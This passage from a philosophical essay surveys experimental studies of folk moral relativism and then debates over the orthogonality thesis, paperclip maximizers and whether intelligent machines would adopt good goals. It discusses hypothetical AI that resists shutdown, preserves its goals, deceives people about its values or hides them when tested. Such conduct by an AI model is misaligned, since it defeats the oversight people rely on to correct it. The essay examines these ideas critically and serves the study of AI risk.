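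To check whether the students were relativists about everything, the team told 88 students at Duke University about a Mamilon who disagreed with a classmate. Average agreement that at least one of them must be wrong was 3.3 when the dispute was moral, such as whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and 5.5 when it was about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon rode into battle in a helicopter.

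Students might also have taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". The last study therefore asked 90 Duke students either whether at least one belief must be incorrect or whether at least one person must lack a good reason for their belief. On the moral cases, average agreement was 2.9 for the first question and 4.4 for the second. So students seem to distinguish truth from justification. But this combination is odd for a relativist, because if Mamilon standards can make a Mamilon's belief true, one would expect them to provide good reasons for it too.

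### The judge and the killer

In these studies the Pentar only judges stabbings, and the people who commit them are the same whether the second judge is Sam, a Mamilon or a Pentar. The results therefore bear on appraiser relativism, such as James Dreier's speaker relativism, on which the standard comes from whoever makes the judgment. They provide little evidence about agent relativism, such as Harman's, on which the standard comes from whoever acts.

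Suppose a human stabs someone and a Pentar calls the act permissible. An appraiser relativist can say that the Pentar speaks truly, because Pentar values don't condemn stabbing. An agent relativist judges the act by the human's values, and will say the Pentar is mistaken if those values condemn it. Now suppose a Pentar does the stabbing and a human calls it wrong. The appraiser relativist can agree with the human, but the agent relativist can't if Pentar values permit the act.

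Sarkissian and colleagues varied the killer's nationality in only one study, with 118 Charleston students. Half read that the killer and the stabber were American, and half that they were Algerian. The difference in nationality had no overall effect on the students' answers, though they were especially likely to say that somebody must be wrong when everyone in the story came from their own culture. The study is a weak test of agent relativism, since nothing in the story suggests that Algerians approve of stabbing strangers.

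### When the Pentar does the killing

Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013) tested agent relativism directly in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*. They recruited 991 people online, mostly from the United States and India, to read about two cargo ships. On Mr. Johnson's ship, everyone accepts depriving sailors of food as a punishment, but nobody accepts whipping. On Mr. Williams's ship, it is the other way round. Each officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Forty-six percent of participants called Johnson's whipping permissible, and 61% said so of Williams's. The agent relativists, who condemned Johnson but not Williams, made up 17%.

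Participants also read that a sailor from each ship had called the *other* ship's whipping permissible. An agent relativist should say that the claim about Williams is true, because his own crew accepts whipping, and that the claim about Johnson is false. An appraiser relativist should say the reverse, because the sailor defending Johnson comes from the ship that accepts whipping. Of the participants, 14% answered like agent relativists and 8% like appraiser relativists.

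In a second experiment, with 653 people in the United States, some participants read about a version of the Pentars who value beauty, don't care about life and believe that murder is permissible. Their neighbours the Rococars value life and believe that murder is wrong. One member of each species kills his newborn child because it is extremely ugly. Other participants read about the ships again, or about two sons who each put their elderly parents in an expensive home. One son lives in a country where this is his duty, and the other in a country where his duty is to care for them himself.

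| Act | Permissible (or a duty) when the agent's group disapproves | Permissible (or a duty) when the agent's group approves | Participants who changed their verdict to match the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping a sailor | 23% | 43% | 21% |
| Killing an ugly child | 8% | 26% | 21% |
| Putting parents in a home | 24% | 84% | 62% |

About three quarters of participants therefore denied that the Pentar's killing was permissible, although the Pentar had acted on his own values. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to asking about a paperclip maximizer that kills. Harman could still accept the result, because his relativism concerns whether an agent should have acted differently. Participants were asked whether it is permissible *that* the Pentar killed his newborn, which sounds like an evaluation of an event.

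The high figure for the elderly parents needn't be a sign of relativism. In the story, the parents in one country think their son has failed in his duty, and the parents in the other think their son has done his. Someone who holds that children everywhere should care for their parents in the way the parents expect would give different verdicts on the two sons. A utilitarian might too, because the two sets of parents want different things.

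Answers to the murder story also depended heavily on the wording. Only 20 of the 252 participants said that the Rococar's killing was permissible. But when a Pentar called that killing permissible, 117 said the statement was true. At least 97 people, or 38%, must therefore have called the statement true while denying that the killing was permissible. Speaker relativists can consistently give both answers. But some of these participants may only have meant that the statement was a fair report of what Pentars think, which an objectivist could also accept.

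### Does the alien know what a stabbing is?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected a different misunderstanding. A reader might assume that the Mamilon thinks the stabbing is a ritual the victim agreed to, or that a being obsessed with pentagons doesn't know that people mind being stabbed. The two judges would then be evaluating different acts, so both could be right even if objectivism is true.

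The researchers first repeated the original experiment with 615 Americans and found the same pattern, with averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They then asked participants what they had assumed about the second judge. Agreement that the judge understood people's aversion to being harmed fell from 5.7 for the American to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who made this assumption were more likely to say that somebody must be wrong. But this assumption didn't explain the whole effect, because answers still differed between the three versions when the researchers controlled for it.

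In two further experiments, Sousa and colleagues ruled out the readings that would excuse the act by saying, for example, that Dylan's counterpart stabbed an innocent person against their will. They also replaced the rating scale with three options. The first experiment had 244 participants and included the killing and the stabbing. The second had 238 participants, used only the stabbing, and varied what the alien could feel and understand.

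| Who calls the act "not wrong" | Only the judge who condemns it is correct | Both are correct | There is no truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| A Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| An alien without love, pleasure or pain | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| An alien that feels these and understands why humans hate being stabbed | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| An alien that understands this but feels none of them | 70% | 23% | 7% |
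| An alien that neither feels nor understands | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The alien that understands without feeling most resembles a paperclip maximizer, which would predict human reactions very well if it needed to. Most participants thought this alien was mistaken, but 23% said that it and the American were both correct, compared with 6% for the alien that also had feelings. A sizeable minority therefore seem to think that a being's emotional life affects whether its moral judgments can be true.

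Sousa and colleagues then made the foreigner the agent. Baako is a Mamilon whose people see nothing wrong with parents killing healthy children they find unattractive, and he kills his own child for that reason. An outsider says this is inherently wrong, whatever the prevailing cultural norms. Of the participants who read this version, 92% said the outsider was correct. When the child instead had a deadly, contagious disease, only 37% did. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people are objectivists about harm when they see it as unjust, and that they apply this standard to other cultures too. But Baako is human, and all the participants were Americans recruited online. The researchers also changed several things about the original experiment at once, so they can't say which change made people more objectivist.

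### Disagreement without error

The Moral Twin Earth argument relies on the assumption that when two speakers disagree, at least one of them says something false. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers accept this assumption.

In their first experiment, with 248 people, a speaker says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and an American called Jim answers, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some participants rated whether at least one of the judgments must be incorrect, and their average rating was 5.1 when the first speaker was American but 3.8 when he was an alien Pentar. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No", and their average barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.4. A second experiment, with 521 people, asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. When the first speaker was a Pentar, the average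 rating was 5.8 for whether they disagree but only 4.2 for whether one of them must be incorrect. In a third experiment, the gap between these two ratings nearly vanished when the Pentar was wrong about a factual matter, involving Napoleon and a helicopter.

Khoo and Knobe explain this by suggesting that moral claims may work partly as proposals about what the people in the conversation are to accept. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree although neither has said anything true or false. Similarly, the doctor and the machine could disagree about what the machine should do even if both their claims were true, each by a different standard. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, also argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for analytic naturalism, one of the theories that Moral Twin Earth seemed to threaten.

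These experiments kept the original description of the stabbing, so the objection raised by Sousa and colleagues also applies here. If participants thought the Pentar had misunderstood what happened, they might find Jim's "No" a good way to correct it. That would explain some of the gap without any special theory of moral language. However, the second experiment also found a smaller gap when both speakers were American (6.0 for disagreement and 5.4 for error), and a misunderstanding is less likely in that case.

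### Robots in a mine

Aliens that care only about shapes are hard to imagine, so studies of robots may be a better guide to how people judge machines. In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, a runaway train is carrying four miners who will die unless it is diverted onto a track where it will kill one person. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot must decide whether to divert it. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice one person for the four, and they blamed it more if it didn't.

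In 2025, Malle and a larger group reported thirteen studies, including some in Japan, and found that people's norms for humans and robots are broadly similar, although the earlier result had suggested a different norm for machines. The difference in blame did hold up, with people blaming a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice the one. This may be because they sympathise with a person who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot, though the evidence for this was mixed.

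So people can hold a machine to much the same standard as a human and still blame it differently for falling short. We therefore can't simply infer what they think it should do from how much they blame it. These studies show that being a machine needn't change the standard, but the repair robot isn't described as wanting anything that conflicts with human welfare, so they leave open whether alien values would change it.

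### What can usage settle?

People's answers may also depend on how they want to appear. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss et al., 2025) found that people see relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists. Participants' answers shifted when they tried to impress somebody who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when they were merely told that such a person would evaluate them. It is therefore unclear how much a wish to seem tolerant affected the answers about Mamilons and Pentars.

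Even sincere answers are limited evidence. Khoo and Knobe imagine foreign researchers who want to know what the English word "here" means. The researchers describe one speaker who says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and another, somewhere else, who says that the speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second. If English speakers reply that one of the two must be incorrect, their reply helps to show how they understand "here", but it also depends on their beliefs about physics, which could be false. Similarly, if a large majority judge that the Pentar who kills his child did wrong, their answers may be evidence about moral words without showing that he did wrong, or that he had any reason to spare the child.

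The link to "should" is even weaker, because nobody asked participants in these experiments what a Pentar should do. Participants said whether acts were wrong or permissible, whether something was a duty, and whether judgments were correct.

The 21% who excused the Pentar but not the Rococar presumably know what "permissible" means, so the majorities don't show that everyone else is misusing the language. Quintelier and colleagues conclude that there is no uniform folk morality for philosophers to appeal to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) also cites evidence that people's intuitions about relativism vary widely. We would expect such variation if context supplies the standard for moral words, as in Angelika Kratzer's analysis of "should", but also if everyone meant the same thing and some people were wrong about morality.

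## What can be inferred about an artificial agent's goals?

A being that cares only about pentagons could understand exactly why humans hate being stabbed. Many people nevertheless expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to behave well, and their reasoning seems to go roughly like this:

1. A very intelligent machine will know what it should do.
2. Whoever knows what they should do does it.
3. So a very intelligent machine will do what it should.

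If this argument works, we can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will behave well, without knowing its goals. Whether it works depends on what "should" means in the argument.

Suppose "should" is the "should" of advice, so that an agent should do whatever best serves its own values. Both premises are then plausible, because an intelligent machine will be good at working out what serves its values, and an outcome-directed agent does what it expects to serve them. But it follows only that the machine will serve its own values well, so if it values paperclips, it will make its million paperclips and let the five patients die.

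If the "should" is moral, the argument reaches the conclusion people were hoping for, but its premise that agents do whatever they know they should do is much harder to accept. The theorist who cares about nobody seems to know that he should save the patients, yet he does nothing. Even motivational internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgment motivates a rational person somewhat, and a machine somewhat motivated to save five people might still prefer to make paperclips.

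The argument is tempting because we can read its second line as advice and the other two as morality:

| Meaning of "should" | The machine will know what it should do | Whoever knows it does it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice throughout | Plausible | Plausible | It will serve its own values |
| Moral throughout | Plausible if there is a moral truth it can learn | Disputed | It will act well |
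| Advice in the second line, moral in the others | Plausible if there is a moral truth it can learn | Plausible | Doesn't follow |

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the moral version requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each of the three claims a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent, would give the combination a probability of 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Häggström is sceptical of it but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

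### Heaps of 91 pebbles

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct. They agree about small heaps, such as 23 or 29, but have fought wars over large ones. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and it took his people centuries to see that it wasn't. A war over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

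The reader can work out that a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, though the pebble-sorters can't. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect.

The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A few relativists warn that the machines might favour heaps of eight, but most pebble-sorters find this absurd. They argue that more intelligent creatures have always made better heaps, since their nearest animal relatives make only tiny heaps and fish make none. They think that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have become clever enough to see its mistake and rewritten its goal to favour 101 or 103.

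They are wrong because the machine would know, as we do, that 91 isn't prime, and would care no more about that than we do. In the terms of the argument above, it would know which heaps are correct without being motivated to build them.

One reader of the parable objected that a machine programmed to make "correct" heaps would soon realise that its makers meant primes, and would never build a heap of eight. This seems right for a machine whose goal is to make whatever heaps the word "correct" refers to, because learning more about the word changes what it does. Biko's machine, however, has the number 91 in its goal. A machine's intelligence helps the pebble-sorters only if they have already given it a goal that refers to their standard.

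The parable shows that people who share a standard may wrongly think it obvious that any intelligent being would adopt it. It doesn't refute moral realism, though. We see no reason to care whether a heap's size is prime, so we easily believe that a machine wouldn't care either. A moral realist thinks suffering is different because it gives everyone a reason to prevent it.

### The orthogonality thesis

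The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the general claim behind the parable in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. For example, a highly intelligent agent could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

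Not every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. His simplest argument relies on a standard design in which a program has a utility function and separate machinery for forecasting and planning. Programmers could replace a function that counts paperclips with one that counts surviving patients without changing the machinery.

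Neural networks and humans aren't built like that, so Armstrong adds arguments that don't depend on the design. One starts from his opponents' view that some goal G can't be combined with high intelligence. If they're right, a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with goal G would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. It would fail even with an excellent motive, such as a powerful being that will destroy everyone unless they design the agent, and that truthfully promises never to use the design. His opponents also have to say that the society couldn't achieve G by pursuing it directly, however motivated its members were, which Armstrong thinks conflicts with everything we know about human nature.

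He also appeals to the variety of human motives, which include those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can probably build one that wants what some human has wanted, for example by making a digital copy of that person's brain.

These are good arguments that such agents could exist. For agents people could build, Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely. In an online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it meant that people who trust a clever machine to find the right morality had to argue for that view instead of assuming it.

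*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of moving from the claim that such an agent is possible to the claim that it is likely, and suggests that they may have overestimated the chance of hostile AI as a result. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the modest conclusion that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will aim at human welfare, the objective moral good or anything else in particular.

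### Can a moral realist accept it?

The orthogonality thesis may sound like a form of moral anti-realism, since it allows an intelligent agent to want anything. But it concerns what agents can want, not what is worth wanting. Bostrom describes several ways in which it could be true even if there are moral facts:

- Beliefs about what is good might not motivate anybody without a suitable desire, as David Hume thought.
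- Such beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire for paperclips could override them.
- A highly intelligent agent might never acquire these beliefs.
- A powerful planning system might be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

A realist such as Derek Parfit can therefore accept the thesis and still call the paperclip maximizer irrational for ignoring the patients' deaths. Bostrom needn't disagree, because by "intelligent" he doesn't mean "rational" in Parfit's sense. For example, Parfit describes a man who is irrational because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but who might still be very good at planning.

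*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. This would follow if high intelligence guaranteed a full grasp of those truths, and if grasping them moved an agent strongly enough to override its other desires. Bostrom's definition of intelligence guarantees neither. But the definition is narrow, and people who fear superintelligence usually imagine a machine that is better than us at nearly everything, including moral reasoning.

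### Would the machine reconsider?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this gap undermines the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that a machine needs general intelligence to escape control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. But the second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given end.

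Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can think "I can't win if someone turns me off" and "I can win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent". But it supposedly never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win. A machine clever enough to look beyond the board for ways of winning should be clever enough to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

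Häggström agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could ask whether another goal would be better, since it can consider anything we can. But it needs a criterion to decide this, and while it is still a paperclip maximizer, its criterion is paperclips. It therefore compares how many paperclips it would get by keeping its present goal and by adopting another, such as preserving ecosystems. It will nearly always decide to keep its present goal.

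There are exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it can find unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom describes an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal because others won't deal with it otherwise. So an agent might come to value honesty for its own sake, even if it adopted that value only as a means to its earlier goals.

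Müller and Cannon include "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" among the thoughts that the Go program lacks in the usual story. Häggström answers that whether this sentence is true depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the sentence is false, because the number of wins is among the things held equal. A superintelligent machine would then reject it, just as it would reject "the moon is made of green cheese". If it means less pleasure minus suffering in the world, the sentence may well be true, and the machine can believe it but might reply that it cares about Go. Moving from one meaning to the other is the same switch between two standards that made the opening argument look valid.

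Häggström admits that his own reasoning is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, only a machine with the goal of making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. His answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is what the Tall Order denies.

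Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that knows its goals are wrong but lacks the motivation to change them. They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine could lack moral motivation and still have plenty of another kind. Unlike the depressed doctor who can't get out of bed, the paperclip maximizer has a strong motivation to make paperclips, which is why it is dangerous.

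### What counts as a paperclip?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) begins by arguing that the maximizer's goal, "maximize paperclips", is imprecise. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap if anybody used it. It also doesn't specify whether a paperclip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who could use the clip, into paperclips. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

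It is hard to see how a machine could learn what its own goal is. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard the machine used to correct its goal would seem to be its real goal. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard, which is too formal to count as a goal in itself. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would look for the specification of "paperclip" that fits best with its beliefs, plans and other aims. It would reject a specification that both required and prohibited tiny paperclips, for example.

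He then argues that coherence leads to ethics:

1. An agent that plans coherently must cooperate with its future selves, because otherwise it will work against its own plans.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a distinct successor that carries on its project.
3. By the same reasoning, the people who designed the machine are its predecessors in a project they share. Their intentions help to determine what its goal is, and they wanted *useful* paperclips.
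4. The designers' goals in turn depend on other people's, so the machine has to make its goal cohere with everyone's. Reasoning impartially about everyone's goals is, plausibly, just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from successors to predecessors looks weakest. A machine can find out exactly what its designers intended without making their intention its own. Owen Wingrave knows what his family raised him for, and he still doesn't want to be a soldier. Petersen could answer that Owen already has goals of his own, whereas the machine is still working out what its goal is. That difference is real, but the machine would still need some reason to resolve the vagueness in its goal as its makers intended, when other specifications cohere just as well and are easier to satisfy.

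Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. (Six independent claims, each with a probability of 0.82, would have a joint probability of about 0.30.) He also accepts that the argument would not apply if programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and we would "still be in serious trouble".

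### Morality as one more subject

Some realists argue more directly that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them by reasoning. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there can't be married bachelors. It would work out these truths by reasoning rather than observation, and these realists see no reason its reasoning would fail only on morality. They point out that natural selection built humans to reproduce, yet humans used their general intelligence to question the desires it gave them. On their view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little, because we can equally imagine a brilliant creationist and would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

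The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that, in the usual story, the maximizer masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive us but never uses it to question its instructions. He admits that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

Other realists reply that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, and that coherence may not be enough to reach the moral truth. On this view, there are many fully coherent views of the world, and reasoning leads a thinker to one near where it began. Humans may have started close to the moral truth, but a mind with a very different starting point could reason perfectly and never reach it. The coherent Caligula fits this account because he makes no logical mistake. This also weakens the comparison with calculus, where someone who denies a theorem ends up contradicting themselves.

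The argument from general reasoning also supports only the premise that the machine will *know* what it morally should do. Its defenders usually add that a fully rational agent would act on that knowledge. If they include this in the meaning of "intelligent", an intelligent machine will be good by definition, and we have to ask whether the machines engineers are building are intelligent in that sense.

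*Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This depends mainly on the AI being a genuine moral agent, which a bare paperclip maximizer may not be. The paper also observes that agents can break moral laws but not physical ones. Knowing the moral law therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it.

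*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the orthogonality thesis without relying on moral facts. It argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values, which evolved together in living things. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but it links intelligence only to some values, which needn't include concern for anyone else. For example, a machine that had learned everything it knew while making paperclips would also have value-laden intelligence.

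### What language models say and what they do

Today's language models might seem better evidence than imaginary machines. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses doubt that a superintelligent agent would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. Its author asked a language model what a superintelligent computer would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

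The author also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a game in which a player might keep collecting keys without opening any chests. The model rejected this strategy too, but on the grounds that it would be inefficient given the game's objective. This answer was advice, whereas the model's answer about tumours used a moral standard. A paperclip maximizer could have given the advice sincerely, and it could have given the moral answer to keep us happy.

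*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws a bolder conclusion from the decisions that machines face in science fiction. It claims that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. These data describe what human writers imagined. In an automatic analysis of why the fictional machines chose badly, misinterpreted directives accounted for 14.8% of cases, utilitarian calculation for 14.6%, a lack of common sense for 3.7% and a lack of empathy for 0.5%.

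A system can know what people want without wanting it too. If it knows that nobody would trade their life for paperclips, it is less likely to make paperclips *by mistake*. That matters a good deal if the main danger is that a machine will misread its orders, but the maximizer in the original example hasn't misread its orders.

Evidence of this kind is mostly about what a model will say. To find out whether a model acts on its own moral judgments, we would have to compare its judgments with its behavior. We could ask whether an assistant should read a colleague's private letters to finish a task sooner, and then give the same model a task, a deadline and access to the letters. We would then measure how often it reads the letters in the cases where it had said that this would be wrong. We would leave out the cases where it had called this permissible, because reading the letters would then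 be consistent with its judgment. The "moral hypocrisy" described earlier can't replace this comparison, because a model's verdicts and its stated principles are both things the model says.

Even this test could mislead us. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* acknowledges that agents with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them, so a model with such goals might leave the letters alone because it recognised the test. The paper also accepts that a system's goals may generalize badly to new situations, in which case good behaviour with letters would be weak evidence of how the system would behave with power stations.

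If a model often did what it had called wrong, that would count against the claim that anyone who knows what they should do will do it, though an internalist could still deny that the model had made a moral judgment. If it almost never did so, that would be useful evidence about the model and how it was trained. But today's language models all learned from human writing, and companies then trained them to be acceptable to customers. They are a tiny and unusual sample of possible minds, so we can't infer from their behavior how other intelligent agents would behave. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would take an argument that no intelligent agent *could* have certain goals, which examples of well-behaved models can't provide, however many there are.

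### Which standard do designers specify?

If intelligence doesn't give a machine good goals, its designers have to. In 2009, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton discussed how much "consequentialism" leaves unspecified for this purpose. A machine told only to bring about the best outcome has no ranking to apply. "Rank outcomes by welfare" is better, but the designers would still have to choose an account of welfare, and that choice could determine whether the factory should melt down the villagers' houses. They would also have to specify whose welfare counts and whether to compare totals or averages. Once the machine acts, its actions will depend on some answer to these questions, even if philosophers haven't agreed on one.

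In the 2009 argument on LessWrong about "should", one participant, hoping to avoid writing any values into the code, proposed a single program that takes a creature as its input and becomes a tool for realizing that creature's values. It would serve humanity if given humanity, and make paperclips if given a paperclip maximizer. He expected rocks and trees to be valid inputs too, because he couldn't see how to rigorously define the difference between them and us.

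Yudkowsky replied that nobody would build the same program for humans and for paperclip maximizers. Human values have complications that a program could learn only if its designers built in the right structure, and a program with no built-in structure couldn't generalize from evidence at all.

The program works out what would serve whoever is put into it, so it is an excellent source of advice, for a murderer as much as for a doctor. Even with better engineering, somebody would still have to decide whether the input should be one person, a company or the whole of humanity. The program can't be used to decide this, because it has no values until it has an input.

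Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its language model to have, instead uses "ethical" in its ordinary sense, to refer to whatever the word refers to under the true theory of metaethics. This is like telling the pebble-sorters' machine to make "correct" heaps instead of heaps of 91. If the ordinary word refers to one determinate standard, a capable model could discover that its makers were wrong about a particular case, as Biko was. But if different speakers use "ethical" for different standards, as relativists think, the instruction doesn't specify which one the model should use.

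Specifying a standard is also different from getting a machine to adopt it. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a machine's final goal as a point that may move as the machine reflects on it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal can settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, the goal always ends up at the objectively correct morality. A third possibility is that there are a moderate number of resting places, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. Designers then wouldn't need to get the goal exactly right, as long as it started close enough to a good resting place.

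Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers were competent, we can ask what goal they meant to give it. If they copied a human mind, we can expect it to have inherited some human motives, though the copying might corrupt them. And whatever its final goal, it will probably pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence and keeping its present goals. We can make this last prediction without knowing the agent's values, but because it holds for almost any values, seeing it come true would reveal little about them. For example, a paperclip maximizer and a machine devoted to caring for patients would both have a reason to protect their power supply, so we couldn't tell them apart by that behavior.

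## Must a consequentialist prefer the best-ranked outcome, even one without humans?

Designers who told a machine to rank outcomes by welfare might not like the outcome it ranked highest. Suppose there are two possible futures. In one, ten billion people live out their lives, each with a welfare of 1 from now on, where 0 means that living is neither good nor bad for someone. In the other, all ten billion die painlessly tonight and are replaced by a trillion machine minds, each also with a welfare of 1. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it ranks the machine future, with a total of a trillion, above the human future, with a total of ten billion.

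It may seem that anyone who accepts total utilitarianism has to hope for the machines. But reaching that conclusion takes three steps:

1. Total utilitarianism ranks the machine future above the human one.
2. Someone who accepts the theory judges that the machine future is better.
3. That person prefers the machine future.

The first step is arithmetic, and it would hold even if nobody accepted the theory. The second depends on what the person believes. Many people who see what total utilitarianism implies here will decide that the theory is wrong, as many do when they learn that it requires Franz to commit a murder. The third depends on what the person wants. The theorist who cares about nobody judges that saving the five patients is better but doesn't prefer it. A total utilitarian who loves her family may judge that the machine future is better and still dread it.

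### Is it fitting to prefer the machines?

Portmore suggests that one outcome is better than another if it is fitting to prefer the first. This is one of several accounts that explain value by the attitudes that things merit. Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing also defended such accounts.

A preference can be useful without being fitting. If a powerful machine threatened to torture everyone who didn't prefer a universe of paperclips, we would have an excellent reason to acquire that preference, but the threat wouldn't make such a universe any better. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, and they disagree about how to distinguish such reasons from the right kind without relying on the notion of value.

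If the account is correct, someone who judges the machine future better is also judging that it is fitting to prefer it. She can't consistently add that her own preference for the human future is just as fitting, if "fitting" means fitting for everyone. But her judgment doesn't determine what she will want. She may go on preferring the human future, just as someone may stay frightened of a spider after judging it harmless.

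On Suikkanen's account, the better outcome is the one it is fitting for an impartial spectator to prefer. None of the ten billion people is in that spectator's position, so on his account the machine future could be better even though it is fitting for a human to prefer the human one.

This lets a consequentialist accept the ranking without being ashamed of preferring a different outcome, but she still has to decide what to do. If she should bring about the best outcome, she should replace humanity, even though it is fitting for her to hope that nobody does. If she should bring about the outcome that it is fitting for *her* to prefer, her theory is agent-relative, and it might give a machine in her place a different aim.

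### A consequentialist with other motives

Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist needn't be motivated by the theory's own test of right and wrong. In his example, Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. Linda seems depressed, and Juan considers making an extra trip to see her, although he could give the fare to a charity to help dig a well in a village without clean water. Even if the well would do more good, a man who always made that calculation might be a poor husband and do less good over his life than one who sometimes visited his wife without calculating.

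Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan acts out of love for Linda, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life did more harm than the alternatives. A consequentialist judges his motives, like everything else, by their results. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong even if it comes from the character Juan ought to have.

Attachment to humanity could have a similar defence. People who care about their species may look after its institutions and resist anyone who tries to kill them. If everybody were ready to die whenever somebody presented a calculation showing that the outcome would be better without humans, a machine aiming to kill them would only need to fake the calculation.

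Railton's defence shows that a total utilitarian need not *want* the machines to replace us, but her theory still implies that she should choose them in the original case. The sum is correct by stipulation, so an attachment that stopped her from choosing them would lose 1,000 − 10 = 990 billion units of welfare. To make up for that, it would have to produce at least as much welfare elsewhere.

### When the ranking reverses

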